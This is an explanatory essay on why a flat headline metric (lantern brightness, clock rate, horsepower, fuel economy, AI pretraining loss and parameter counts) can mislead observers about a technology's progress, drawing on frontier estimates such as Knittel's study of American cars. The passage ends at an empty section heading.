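# When observers track one number and producers optimise another

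## Headline measures, producers' aims and claims of stagnation

Outside observers tend to judge a technology by a single number, such as miles per gallon for cars, clock rate for processors, or error in predicting text for AI language models. Producers usually want something else, such as profit, low running costs or fewer breakdowns. The number can therefore stay flat for years while the product improves, and someone watching only the number may claim that progress has ended. Sometimes that claim is correct, but the number alone is not enough to establish it.

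### A lantern with two attributes

Suppose a few firms make camping lanterns, and buyers care only about how bright a lantern is, in lumens, and how many hours it runs on a charge. A brighter lantern drains its battery sooner. In the first year, the best lantern anyone can build delivers 4,000 lumen-hours per charge. A firm can sell a lantern that gives 400 lumens for 10 hours, 800 lumens for 5 hours, or 200 lumens for 20 hours.

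Engineers then improve the batteries and the light-emitting diodes, and the total grows by 10 percent a year, reaching about 10,400 lumen-hours after ten years. Campers find 400 lumens bright enough and hate recharging, so the firms keep brightness the same and use the whole gain to extend running time from 10 hours to about 26. Over the same period, a hiking magazine has printed a chart of lantern brightness every year. The line is flat, and a columnist writes that lanterns stopped improving a decade ago.

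Brightness and running time are *attributes*, measurable qualities of the product. Brightness is also the *headline metric*, the single number outsiders use to judge whether the technology is progressing. The *producer's objective* is whatever the maker is trying to maximise or minimise. Here it is profit, which in this market depends on running time. The columnist has made a *stagnation claim*, a public statement that a technology has stopped or nearly stopped improving.

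The *trade-off frontier* is the set of best combinations that anyone can build at a given time. In this case it is the curve through 800 lumens for 5 hours, 400 for 10 and 200 for 20. *Measurement of the evolution of technology* (2018) defines it as the set of points "just barely reachable at the current state-of-the-art". Technical progress moves the frontier outward.

The columnist is right that lanterns on sale have not got brighter, but wrong to infer that the firms could not have made them brighter. In year ten any of the firms could have built a lantern of about 1,040 lumens that ran for the original 10 hours, but none did because campers would not have paid for it. The columnist mistook the magazine's chart of the points firms chose on the frontier for a chart of the frontier itself.

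Economists have estimated frontiers of this sort for real goods. Newell, Jaffe and Stavins (1999), in *The Induced Innovation Hypothesis and Energy-Saving Technological Change*, describe an air conditioner by its cooling capacity, the power it draws and the real cost of producing it, so that cost becomes one more attribute. At any given date they approximate the frontier as

$$\ln k = a + b_1 \ln f + b_2 \ln c$$

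where $k$ is cost, $f$ is power drawn and $c$ is cooling capacity. The coefficient $b_1$ gives the percentage change in cost that goes with a 1 percent change in power drawn, and one would expect it to be negative, since a thriftier machine costs more to build. By fitting the equation to the models on sale and letting the coefficients change over time, they can pull apart movements that a simple chart of energy efficiency lumps together. The whole frontier may shift, so that the same machine costs less (mostly a change in $a$). It may tilt, so that saving energy adds less to the cost than it used to (a change in $b_1$). Or manufacturers may simply offer different models from a menu that was already open to them.

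Their data include a real counterpart to the lantern. Among 735 models of room air conditioner offered between 1958 and 1993, average cooling capacity barely changed, going from 10,800 to 10,600 British thermal units per hour. Over the same years, average power draw fell from 1.9 to 1.2 kilowatts, cooling per watt rose by about half, and the index of real production cost fell by more than half, even though the average catalogue price rose from $248 to $548 before adjusting for inflation. A chart of cooling capacity alone would have shown none of this improvement. The averages count every catalogue model equally, regardless of sales, and the cost figures are derived from prices on the assumption that markups held steady. Neither weakness seems large enough to account for changes of this size.

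Newell and colleagues also found that changes in energy prices affected which feasible models manufacturers offered for sale, but that the overall rate of innovation did not respond to energy prices or regulation. The trend in a headline measure can therefore turn up or down even when engineers are improving the product at the same rate as before.

### Why a line goes flat

The lantern firms could have made their lanterns brighter, but they used their gains for other improvements. The best-known candidate for a real case is fuel economy in cars.

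Suppose instead that above 400 lumens the diode overheats, and each further lumen needs a heavier heat sink and costs more than the last. The firms would stop at 400 even if campers wanted 600. Raising the number has become too difficult and expensive, as happened with processor clock rates, so the columnist has a point about brightness. But if running time is still increasing, the lanterns are still improving in a way the magazine doesn't plot. The technology would have truly stalled only if the firms could find no worthwhile gain in any attribute that buyers care about, including cost.

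In another version of the example, the magazine's figures are at fault. Its light meter may top out at 400 lumens, or manufacturers may have switched from quoting peak brightness to quoting the average over a full charge, so that a new lantern rated at 400 outshines an old one with the same rating. Either way, the statistic no longer measures what it used to, and a line that is flat for this reason would look the same whether lanterns were getting better, standing still or getting worse.

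These explanations often hold at the same time, and one can cause another. When heat makes each extra lumen more expensive, a sensible firm moves its engineers onto running time, so the rising cost is the reason for the choice. Any firm deciding where to spend a gain compares what it would cost with what buyers would pay for it, which makes it hard to separate choosing not to raise the headline number from being unable to afford to. It helps to estimate what it would have cost, in a given year, to raise that number by 10 percent and leave every other attribute alone. The makers were choosing if that cost was falling while the number stayed the same, but had met a limit if it was rising steeply.

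Whether a stagnation claim holds depends on why the number stopped rising. If makers used real gains to improve other attributes, the claim is false. If the number had become too expensive to raise, the claim is true of that attribute, and true of the technology only if the other attributes have also stopped improving. If the statistic is broken, the claim is unsupported but not disproved. Lanterns might still have stalled, and someone would have to measure them properly to find out.

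The lantern example suggests that a flat headline metric can show that a technology has stalled only alongside evidence about the attributes the metric leaves out, the cost of improving the one it tracks, and whether the method of measurement stayed the same.

Judging a claim of stagnation also takes patience, because even attributes that improve enormously seldom do so smoothly. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) analysed about 1.74 million product records from two distributors of electronic components and tracked 29 attributes, including memory clock rate. They defined the frontier as the best one percent of each year's products and counted an advance whenever it moved by more than about 26 percent between one usable year and the next. Of these bursts, 77.8 percent lasted a single year. Over the three years beginning with an advance, the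 first year supplied an average of 79.3 percent of the total gain. They cite Sood and Tellis (2005), who found the same stepwise pattern in 14 technologies. The high threshold exaggerates the effect somewhat, since an attribute that improved by 5 percent every year would never register an advance, but three or four flat years in one attribute are still weak evidence of stagnation.

For the typical attribute in the same records, only 1.46 percent of products came within a quarter of the frontier value, the best available. Nearly all products therefore fell well short of what makers could do on that measure, presumably because most buyers wanted something else from the part, such as a low price or a fit with an existing design. M'Hamdi and Jeong propose similar explanations but had no prices or sales volumes to test them with.

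### How a language model's loss works

In AI, the number that most resembles the magazine's brightness figure comes from *pretraining*, the first stage of building a language model. A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. During pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and keep adjusting it to give more probability to the token that actually came next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) point out in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, that a model can learn a lot from predicting tokens. Finishing the sentence "The square root of 4 is" takes a little arithmetic, and naming the author of *A Room of One's Own* takes a fact about the world.

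*Pretraining loss* is the average error of these predictions on text that the developers kept out of training. Lower is better. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the model some invented probabilities. After "I", it assigns 0.1 to "really". After "I really", it assigns 0.5 to "like". After "I really like", it assigns 0.2 to "chocolate". The error on each word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer:

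- "really": −ln 0.1 = 2.303
- "like": −ln 0.5 = 0.693
- "chocolate": −ln 0.2 = 1.609

The three errors add up to 4.605, and dividing by three gives a loss of 1.535. A model that put probability 1 on the right word every time would score zero. If a better model gave "chocolate" a probability of 0.4, that word's error would drop to 0.916 and the loss to 1.304. For a text of $T$ predicted tokens, where $p_t$ is the probability given to the correct token at position $t$, the formula is

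$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p_t$$

Researchers also call this quantity cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity.

After pretraining, developers train a model further before selling it. This *post-training* teaches the model to follow instructions, reason and carry out tasks. It uses worked examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model tries things and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Raschka's account is roughly that pretraining gives the model knowledge and post-training lets it draw on that knowledge. *Inference* is running the finished model to answer users. It uses computation for every token, and a developer can get better answers by using more, letting the model write out intermediate steps before it replies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by more than 100 independent experts, found that improvements since January 2025 had come increasingly from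 post-training and extra computation during inference, whereas earlier ones had come largely from bigger models and more pretraining.

Pretraining loss does not reflect those later gains, because developers measure it before post-training begins. Raschka notes that it also does not measure success at tasks, though it has tracked performance well in practice. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never produces the letter Z would have infinite loss, because it gives zero probability to every word containing one, but it could be arbitrarily capable in all other respects.

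Changing the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, can also change the loss. In the chocolate example the three probabilities multiply to 0.01, so the model gave the rest of the sentence a 1 percent chance. Suppose a different tokenizer splits "chocolate" in two and the model still gives the whole a 1 percent chance. The errors still add up to 4.605, but they are now averaged over four tokens, so the loss falls by a quarter to 1.151 even though the model predicts no better than before. Switching to longer tokens raises the loss and can hide a real improvement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a worry of this kind about OpenAI's published losses, since the company changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

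Those losses matter because of *wall claims*, which hold that more computation and data no longer bring AI worthwhile gains. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's losses barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, but have fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than before. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues on safety grounds that the whole industry should use loss as a common measure of progress.

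Ivanov estimated how much models could improve while their pretraining loss stayed flat, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Anyone can download the trained parameters of such models, which work through a problem before answering. Ivanov fitted a linear equation that predicts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, from its pretraining loss and release date. Among models with equal loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight models of the period gained 13.3 points a year, so roughly half the usual pace of improvement would continue even if loss stayed flat. The comparison with the lantern is loose, since a developer does not have to accept a higher loss to gain capability in the way that a lantern firm gives up lumens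 for hours. Ivanov is unsure whether the estimate applies to closed models such as OpenAI's, or to a world in which developers had to hold loss fixed and put all their effort into everything else.

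## Why outsiders follow one number

Anyone who wants to chart a technology for ten years needs a figure that somebody publishes every year. In the lantern example, the magazine's staff could read the lumens off the box, but running time depended on the brightness setting and the weather, and no two firms tested it the same way. The staff could also use brightness to compare makers, since 400 lumens means much the same on any lantern. After a few years of charts, the magazine had a record of brightness that it could not match for any other measure.

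Campers once had good reason to care about brightness. Suppose the earliest lanterns gave 50 lumens, too dim to cook by. Each brighter model was then a better lantern, so a reader could choose well by lumens alone. Once lanterns reached about 400 lumens, campers had enough light, and a brighter model was not necessarily better.

The magazine had little chance of noticing the break, because its staff had never collected figures on running time. Dropping brightness would have meant starting a new chart with a single point and losing the comparison with everything they had printed before. Ten good years also count as evidence for a measure, so it isn't foolish to trust it in the eleventh, but that evidence comes from before the link broke.

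Producers often publicise the number themselves. Horsepower was for years one of the easiest figures for car advertisers to promote, according to Consumer Guide's *1963 Oldsmobile Jetfire*, because it summed up acceleration, passing power and ease on the highway. For the 1956 model year, Plymouth announced a 200-horsepower engine to match Ford's 202, according to Time's *The Horsepower Race*. The American Automobile Association had just urged manufacturers to emphasise power less, but Time saw little sign that they were listening. Firms promote a number while it helps sell the product, and outsiders may keep using it long afterwards.

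### Selling processors by the megahertz

A computer processor works through a program in steps timed by an internal clock. The *clock rate* is the number of steps, or cycles, per second, in megahertz (millions) or gigahertz (billions). If a program takes $N$ instructions and the chip completes an average of $I$ instructions per cycle at a clock rate of $f$, the running time is

$$t = \frac{N}{I \times f}$$

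Two chips of the same design need about the same number of cycles for a job, $N/I$, so the one with the higher clock rate finishes sooner. A buyer choosing between versions of one Intel chip could compare them by megahertz and seldom go wrong. Chips of different designs may need very different numbers of cycles, so the clock rate alone doesn't determine which is faster.

By 2004, Intel had promoted clock speed as the main identifying number of its processors for 20 years, according to the Canadian trade site ITBusiness.ca. techpartner.news' *Intel moves beyond megahertz* explains that Intel designed the Pentium 4, introduced in 2000, so that its clock rate could keep rising for years, which meant completing fewer instructions per cycle than the Athlon from its competitor AMD, or even Intel's own Pentium M for laptops. A history page by Museums Victoria attributes this trade-off to the popular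 belief that clock speed was all-important. The two accounts are compatible, since a chip designed to reach higher clock rates would also have appealed to buyers who compared processors by clock speed.

Apple had a reason to attack the practice, because its computers then used PowerPC chips with lower clock rates. At its January 2001 keynote, according to notes in the University of Utah's *Keynote Address*, Apple ran the same image-editing script on a 733-megahertz PowerPC G4 and a 1.5-gigahertz Pentium 4. The G4 finished in 24 seconds and the Pentium in 36. Multiplying time by clock rate gives about 18 billion cycles for the G4 and 54 billion for the Pentium, so the G4 needed about a third as many. Apple called the belief in clock speed the "megahertz myth" and repeated the demonstration that July with newer machines.

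Apple chose the task, so the margin probably overstated its chip's advantage, but one fair counterexample is enough to show that the chip with the higher clock rate isn't always faster. Apple competed with Intel and had published a misleading chart itself. In the mid-1990s it advertised PowerPC with a graph in which the performance of Intel's type of chip had levelled off for good. In fact, Intel's latest Pentiums then performed about as well as the first PowerPC Macs.

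AMD instead launched the Athlon XP under model numbers in October 2001 and, as the trade publication eWeek reported, moved the clock speed to the fine print. The 1800+ ran at 1.53 gigahertz and the 1500+ at 1.33. Tom's Hardware's *Performance Matters* observed that people had judged computers by megahertz for decades and that AMD would struggle to change the habit. AMD still pushed for the change, approving only motherboards whose start-up software displayed the model number instead of the true clock frequency.

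Officially, the new figures compared the chips with AMD's earlier Athlons. InternetNews' *AMD Bows Its Own XP with Athlon* noted that people widely took them as Pentium 4 equivalents, with an 1800+ matching a Pentium 4 at 1,800 megahertz. Halfhill (2002), in *Athlon XP Passes 2GHz*, called them "benchmarketing comparisons with Pentium 4 clock speeds". AMD had rejected clock speed as a metric and then rated its own chips in something very like megahertz, presumably because buyers understood no other units.

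Intel stopped naming its processors by clock rate in 2004. By then heat was making clock rates hard to raise, and the old naming made Intel's efficient Pentium M look weak beside its Pentium 4. Tom's Hardware's *Intel: Processors are not just about Gigahertz* reported that a 3.6-gigahertz Pentium 4 would become the 560 and a 1.8-gigahertz Pentium M the 745, so the chip with half the clock rate would have the higher number. eWeek's *Intel To Play Down Clock Speeds in New Naming Plan* quoted an analyst who thought this was Intel's most important marketing change since the "Intel Inside" campaign.

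Intel's model numbers could not replace clock rate as a measure of progress because they were only labels, and the difference between 560 and 745 did not measure an improvement. Intel still encouraged computer makers to list the clock rate among other features, so outsiders could keep tracking it. A commentator in eWeek thought the change left an opening for companies that make benchmarks, which are standard tests of performance.

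Intel's timing also shows why such announcements are hard to interpret. Clock rate was a poor guide to performance, as Apple and AMD had argued for three years, and Intel stopped promoting it just as it became hard to improve. A firm in that position would make the same announcement whether it had found better ways to improve its product or had run out of ways to improve it.

### How a new definition cut horsepower

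People can also keep using a number after its definition changes. American car makers changed how they measured horsepower in the early 1970s, and the published figures fell sharply as a result.

*Gross* horsepower is the output of a bare engine on a test stand, with no muffler or accessories and with ideal ignition timing. *Net* horsepower is measured on the same kind of stand, but with the engine's normal exhaust, accessories and settings. The Society of Automotive Engineers' *Engine Rating Code* (1971) set out the test conditions for both. Before 1971 most American makers advertised the gross figure. Then California passed a law under which advertisements and manuals for cars of the 1972 model year onward could state only the net figure. The companies switched everywhere to avoid printing two sets of brochures.

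The 8.2-litre engine in the Cadillac Eldorado shows what this did to the record. Ate Up With Motor's *Understanding Gross Versus Net Horsepower Ratings*, a motoring historian's guide, gives these figures:

| Model year | Gross horsepower | Net horsepower |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 400 | not published |
| 1971 | 365 | 235 |

Someone who compared the advertised 400 horsepower with the later 235 would have seen a fall of 41 percent, but most of it came from the change in how horsepower was measured. The new definition accounted for 130 of the 165 lost horsepower. The other 35 were a real loss, about 9 percent on the gross scale, because Cadillac had lowered the engine's compression to suit unleaded petrol. Ate Up With Motor gives a rough estimate of 275 to 285 net horsepower for the 1970 engine, which would put the real loss nearer 15 percent.

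No single conversion factor can make the series consistent, because the gap between gross and net ratings was sometimes 5 or 10 percent and sometimes more than 25, depending on the engine and how much the maker had exaggerated. The largest engine in the 1971 Corvette was advertised at 365 gross horsepower, the same as the Cadillac's, but its net rating was 285, which was 50 higher than the Cadillac's.

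Manufacturers could also keep published horsepower flat on purpose. In 1965 Chevrolet offered a Corvette engine of 396 cubic inches rated at 425 gross horsepower. It enlarged the engine to 427 cubic inches for 1966 and advertised 450 horsepower, then hastily restated the figure as 425. Reviewers didn't believe it, because the new engine was plainly stronger, but a chart of Chevrolet's published ratings would have shown no improvement. Ate Up With Motor suggests several motives for understatement in those years, including insurers' surcharges on powerful cars, pressure from safety campaigners and drag racing rules that sorted cars into classes partly by advertised power.

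American engines did weaken. Pontiac's largest V8 went from 310 net horsepower in its strongest 1973 version to 200 in 1976, under the same definition, as emissions rules took effect. Net outputs did not begin to rise again until electronic fuel injection spread in the 1980s. The change of definition had exaggerated the early losses and, by lowering all the ratings at once, helped dealers obscure which part of the fall was real. Observers in 1972 therefore had poor evidence that engines were getting much weaker, although this soon became true.

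### What AI developers stopped publishing

For language models, the first headline metric was the number of *parameters*, the values inside a model that training adjusts. It had the same advantages that brightness had for the magazine. Developers published it, anyone could compare two models by it, and models with more parameters had generally been better. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion, according to *A Review of Multi-Modal Large Language and Vision Models* (2024). *Size Doesn't Matter* (Romero, 2023) mentions that people had begun to call the steady increase a Moore's law for language models, after the trend in the number of transistors on a chip.

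By early 2023 the link between a model's size and its performance was weakening. The Decoder's *Large language models* cites models such as DeepMind's Chinchilla and Meta's LLaMA, which kept up with larger ones by using more training data or a more efficient design. Then OpenAI released GPT-4 and, for the first time, did not disclose the parameter count. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) also leaves out the hardware, the computation used in training and how the dataset was built, for reasons OpenAI gave as competition and safety.

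A month later the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, compared the race for parameters to the old race for clock speed. He argued that phone chips had become far more powerful while their clock speeds had become almost irrelevant, and that developers should likewise concentrate on what their models could do. Meyer (2023), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman says giant A.I. models are over*, relayed a more mundane motive, that giant models are very expensive to train. Altman's argument about the metric was sound, but he made it just after his company stopped publishing parameter counts, much as Intel made its argument when clock rates were getting difficult to raise.

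Without a parameter count for GPT-4, outsiders relied on the test results OpenAI published, so a producer had again supplied the number they would follow. GPT-4 scored around the top 10 percent of candidates on a simulated bar exam, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored around the bottom 10 percent. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, GPT-4 answered 86.4 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 70.0 percent for GPT-3.5. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) credits the GPT-4 release with setting an industry pattern of presenting benchmark comparisons alongside safety disclosures and admitted limitations.

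The report contained a chart of pretraining loss, but outsiders could make little use of it. OpenAI had measured the loss on its own private code, so no other company could test its models on the same text. The horizontal axis showed computation as a fraction of GPT-4's total, without giving the total. OpenAI did not publish losses that could be compared across several generations of its models until late 2026.

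Other figures came from leaks and inference. The news site Semafor reported that GPT-4 had a trillion parameters, which no other source had confirmed when The Decoder repeated it. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* estimated the size of a later model, GPT-4o, from its speed and price. To serve each user more than 100 tokens a second at the price OpenAI charged, GPT-4o had to be much smaller than GPT-4, probably about an eighth of the size. That came to roughly 200 billion parameters, though the estimate could easily be off by a factor of two. If it is about right, OpenAI's leading model of 2024 was hardly larger than GPT-3, and anyone still judging by parameters would have concluded that there had been almost no progress in four years.

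United Nations University notes in its summary of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) that reported parameter counts have stayed near a trillion for three years, while independent estimates of training computation have kept rising. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all withheld the counts for some of their most resource-intensive systems. The reported counts therefore don't show whether the largest models grew, shrank or stayed the same size.

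Attempts to measure disclosure run into the same problem as horsepower. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they reveal. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the two scores are hard to compare because the 2025 index kept only 9 of the 100 indicators unchanged, made several others stricter and covered a partly different group of companies. Only 7 companies submitted reports, down from 14, and the researchers had to gather public information about the other 6.

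Some of the fall was still real. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed the computation and energy behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Regardless of how the average changed, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most 3 points in 2025 on the 34 indicators about what goes into a model, such as data and computation. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests on which it reported scores. This overlap matters because outsiders had fallen back on benchmark scores, and a model may do well on a question because it has seen the answer.

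### Gaming a number and ignoring it

People who distrust headline numbers often cite Goodhart's law. Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart said that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once the authorities use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the idea its familiar form, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. For example, if a school's funding depends on test results, teachers drill pupils for the test, and the scores rise faster than the pupils' knowledge.

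Goodhart's law applies when producers pursue the metric, but the lantern firms had stopped caring about it and were not trying to influence the magazine's chart.

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom set out a model in 1991 that covers both situations. An employee divides effort between two tasks, $t_1$ and $t_2$, at a personal cost $C(t_1, t_2)$. The employer sees only a noisy measure of each, and pays a fixed wage plus a bonus at rate $\alpha_1$ for measured output on the first task and $\alpha_2$ on the second. The employee keeps adding effort to each task until a little more would cost as much as it earns:

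$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial t_1} = \alpha_1, \qquad \frac{\partial C}{\partial t_2} = \alpha_2$$

Now suppose the employee cares only about total hours, so that an hour on either task is equally tiring. The two conditions can then both hold only if the bonus rates are equal. Even a small difference, such as 5 an hour for the first task and 4 for the second, leads the employee to spend every hour on the first.

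Often the second task can't be measured at all, so $\alpha_2$ is zero. Holmström and Milgrom assume that people will do some unpaid work anyway, out of interest or habit, and ask how large a bonus the employer should offer for the task it can measure. Leaving aside the employee's dislike of risky pay, which lowers the bonus further, the answer is

$$\alpha_1 = B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

$B_1$ is the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured task, and $B_2$ is the same for the unmeasured task. The fraction is how much effort the worker takes away from the unmeasured task for each unit added to the measured one. If $B_1$ and $B_2$ are both 10 and the fraction is one half, the best bonus is 5. If $B_2$ is 20 instead, the best bonus is zero. The paper's example is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores and who therefore neglects curiosity and creative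 thinking, which the tests don't measure. A flat salary may serve the school better than a bonus.

The same reasoning applies to a technology, with buyers' money in place of the employer's bonus. Firms put their effort into the headline metric when buyers reward it, and the other attributes suffer, as Goodhart's law suggests. If buyers reward something else, firms move their effort away from the headline metric. Journalists and investors may keep charting it, but that doesn't change where firms put their effort unless it affects sales.

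Producers who game the number make their product look better than it is, while those who neglect it make theirs look worse. The Pentium 4's clock rate overstated its speed compared with the Athlon's, and many gross horsepower ratings overstated what an engine delivered on the road. After 2023, the parameter count probably understated progress, with models improving faster than they grew.

Producers can inflate a number and later optimise something else, and the earlier inflation then makes the later figures look worse. People judged the engines of the 1970s against Detroit's exaggerated ratings from the 1960s, so the decline looked steeper than it was. Similarly, a chart of clock rates that begins during the megahertz race includes years when Intel raised the number partly by designing chips that did less work per cycle. Once Intel stopped making that trade, clock rates would have risen more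 slowly even if performance had kept improving at the same pace.

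## How cars improved while fuel economy stayed flat

New vehicles produced for the American market averaged 20.5 miles per gallon in the 1981 model year and 20.6 in 2007. In between, the average rose to 22.0 in 1987 and fell to 19.3 in 2004, according to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2026), which has collected data on every new model since 1975. Anyone who judged cars by miles per gallon alone would have seen no progress over those 26 years.

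Between 1981 and 2004, the average weight of vehicles rose by 28 percent, from about 3,200 pounds to 4,111, and their average power roughly doubled, from 102 horsepower to about 210. The horsepower figures are comparable because they all postdate the switch from gross to net ratings. Other things being equal, a heavier or more powerful vehicle burns more fuel per mile, so makers who added weight and power while holding miles per gallon steady must have been getting more work out of each gallon.

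The National Academies' *Real Prospects for Energy Efficiency in the United States* (2010) distinguishes *fuel economy*, which is miles per gallon, from *fuel efficiency*, which is how effectively a vehicle uses its fuel. Fuel economy is the headline metric in this case. A heavy vehicle and a light one with the same technology have the same fuel efficiency but very different fuel economy.

### An equation for the frontier

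To find out how much fuel efficiency had grown, Knittel (2011), in *Automobiles on Steroids*, estimated the trade-off frontier for American vehicles from 1980 to 2006. The air-conditioner study by Newell and colleagues had treated production cost as one more attribute. Knittel had no figures for what each car cost to make, and he distrusted prices as a substitute because markups might have changed along with the structure of the industry. He asked instead how many miles per gallon a maker could get from a vehicle of a given weight and power, for a fixed outlay on the technology that affects fuel use. His equation is

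$$\ln mpg_{it} = T_t + \beta_1 \ln w_{it} + \beta_2 \ln hp_{it} + \beta_3 \ln tq_{it} + X_{it}'B + \varepsilon_{it}$$

The subscript $i$ stands for the model and $t$ for the year. Weight is $w$, and $hp$ is the engine's maximum horsepower, which matters most for acceleration. Torque, $tq$, is the engine's maximum turning force, which matters most for towing. $X$ covers other features that affect fuel use, such as a diesel engine or a manual gearbox, along with a constant for each manufacturer, and $B$ contains their coefficients. The error term $\varepsilon$ covers whatever remains, such as an unusually aerodynamic body. $T_t$ is the level of technology in year $t$, with 1980 set to zero.

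Because the equation is in logarithms, each $\beta$ is an elasticity, the percentage change in fuel economy that goes with a 1 percent change in the attribute. Knittel fitted it separately to 14,423 records of cars and 12,572 of light trucks, which include pickups, vans and most sport utility vehicles. The data cover nearly every vehicle subject to federal fuel economy rules. He gave each version on offer equal weight, though weighting by sales made little difference.

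| | Cars | Light trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Weight ($\beta_1$) | −0.419 | −0.356 |
| Horsepower ($\beta_2$) | −0.262 | −0.071 |
| Torque ($\beta_3$) | −0.045 | −0.303 |
| Technology in 2006 ($T_{2006}$) | 0.511 | 0.497 |

A car that weighs 10 percent less goes about 4 percent further on a gallon, and one with 10 percent less horsepower goes about 2.6 percent further. The estimates for torque in cars and horsepower in trucks are imprecise, which is unsurprising because engines with high horsepower usually have high torque too.

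The regression infers $T_t$ by comparing vehicles from different years after allowing for their weight, power and other listed features. Knittel's charts show that a 3,000-pound car got roughly 10 more miles per gallon in 2006 than in 1980, and a car with 150 horsepower got roughly 12 more. Each year has its own $T_t$, so progress can be fast in one period and slow in another. The term includes whatever raised fuel economy at a given weight and power. During these years, fuel injection replaced the carburettor, engines acquired more valves per cylinder, and automatic gearboxes gained extra gears and stopped wasting energy at highway speeds.

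Knittel concludes that fuel economy could have risen by nearly 60 percent between 1980 and 2006 if weight, horsepower and torque had stayed at their 1980 levels. It rose by about 15 percent. In an earlier draft with the same title, Knittel (2009) had put the potential gain at nearly 50 percent. Neither version explains the revision, but the tables suggest that most of it was arithmetic. In the draft, Knittel estimated $T_{2006}$ for cars at 0.473 and treated this as 47 percent, but a change in a logarithm approximates a percentage change only when it is small. Since $e^{0.473}$ is 1.60, the draft's estimate already implied a gain of 60 percent.

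The published version also allows the fuel saving from a manual gearbox to shrink over time as automatics caught up, which probably raised the estimate from 0.473 to 0.511. Converted exactly, 0.511 is a gain of 67 percent, so "nearly 60" is, if anything, a little low.

### Where the gains went

The elasticities show what happened to the improvement in cars. The average car on offer in 1980 got 22.9 miles per gallon in the laboratory test. With 2006 technology and the same weight and power, it would have got about 38, but the average car on offer in 2006 got 27.1. The table accounts for the difference, using Knittel's coefficients and his averages for the two years.

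| Change from 1980 to 2006 | Effect on the log of fuel economy |
|---|---|
| Better technology | +0.511 |
| Weight up 13.6 percent | −0.419 × ln 1.136 = −0.053 |
| Horsepower up 123 percent | −0.262 × ln 2.233 = −0.210 |
| Torque up 46 percent | −0.045 × ln 1.457 = −0.017 |
| Fewer diesels, and manual gearboxes losing their advantage | about −0.050 |
| Total | +0.180 |

A change of 0.180 is a rise of just under 20 percent, close to the actual 18 percent. Higher horsepower used up about two fifths of the technical gain, and only a third of the gain went into fuel economy.

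Buyers' move from cars to light trucks held the average down further. From 1980 to 2004, fuel economy rose by 19.8 percent for new cars and 15.7 percent for new light trucks, but by less than 6.5 percent for all new vehicles combined. Light trucks use more fuel than cars, and their share of sales grew from roughly 20 percent to over 51 percent.

In Knittel's tables, new vehicles averaged 25.8 miles per gallon in 2006. Returning weight and power to 1980 levels, with no new technology, would have raised that average to 33.1. Restoring the 1980 share of cars as well would have raised it to 36.6. The added weight and power therefore reduced fuel economy about twice as much as the switch to trucks did.

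The EPA's series shows a rise of about 5 percent over the same 26 years, from 19.2 to 20.1 mpg, compared with Knittel's 15 percent. Knittel used unadjusted laboratory ratings, while the EPA estimates fuel economy in real driving and has changed its method over time. A 1980s vehicle has a somewhat higher figure in the EPA's series than the same vehicle would get if built today. Some of the flatness therefore comes from this change in method, although the EPA describes the effect as small for most vehicles.

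### The condition for a flat line

The same accounting works for any technology with a trade-off frontier of this form. Let $m$ be the headline metric and $x_1, x_2, \ldots$ the other attributes. Let $e_j$ be the percentage of $m$ that a maker gives up for 1 percent more of attribute $x_j$. Writing $g$ for a growth rate, and $g_T$ for the rate at which the frontier moves outward,

$$g_m = g_T - \sum_j e_j\, g_j$$

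The headline metric is flat when $g_m = 0$, which means

$$g_T = \sum_j e_j\, g_j$$

The headline metric stays flat when growth in the other attributes, each weighted by how much it lowers that metric, fully offsets the frontier's growth.

Knittel puts average technical progress in cars at 1.87 percent a year. If weight and torque had stayed the same, horsepower would have had to grow by about 7 percent a year to offset that progress and keep fuel economy flat. With weight also growing by 1 percent a year, 5.5 percent would have been enough. The horsepower of cars on offer grew by only about 3 percent a year, so their fuel economy rose somewhat. Across the whole fleet, the switch to trucks offset more of the progress, which kept fuel economy closer to flat.

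Average fuel economy can fall even as the technology improves, if cars gain enough weight and power. This happened between 1987 and 2004, when it dropped by 12 percent. Knittel calculates that it would have risen by roughly 22 percent over those years if weight and power had stayed constant. He reads an earlier engineering study, which held weight, size and acceleration constant, as implying a rise of 12 percent.

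The condition also holds when every term is zero, which is real stagnation. But if the other attributes are growing and each of them lowers the headline metric, a flat line is evidence of progress. Knittel's projections show roughly how much progress is needed to keep fuel economy flat. If weight and power had kept growing at their past rates after 2006 but technology had stopped improving, average fuel economy would have fallen from 25.8 miles per gallon to 17.8 by 2020.

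Any use of the formula leaves out gains that makers put into unlisted attributes, such as quietness or crash protection. A short list of attributes will therefore usually make $g_T$ too small.

### Why makers chose power

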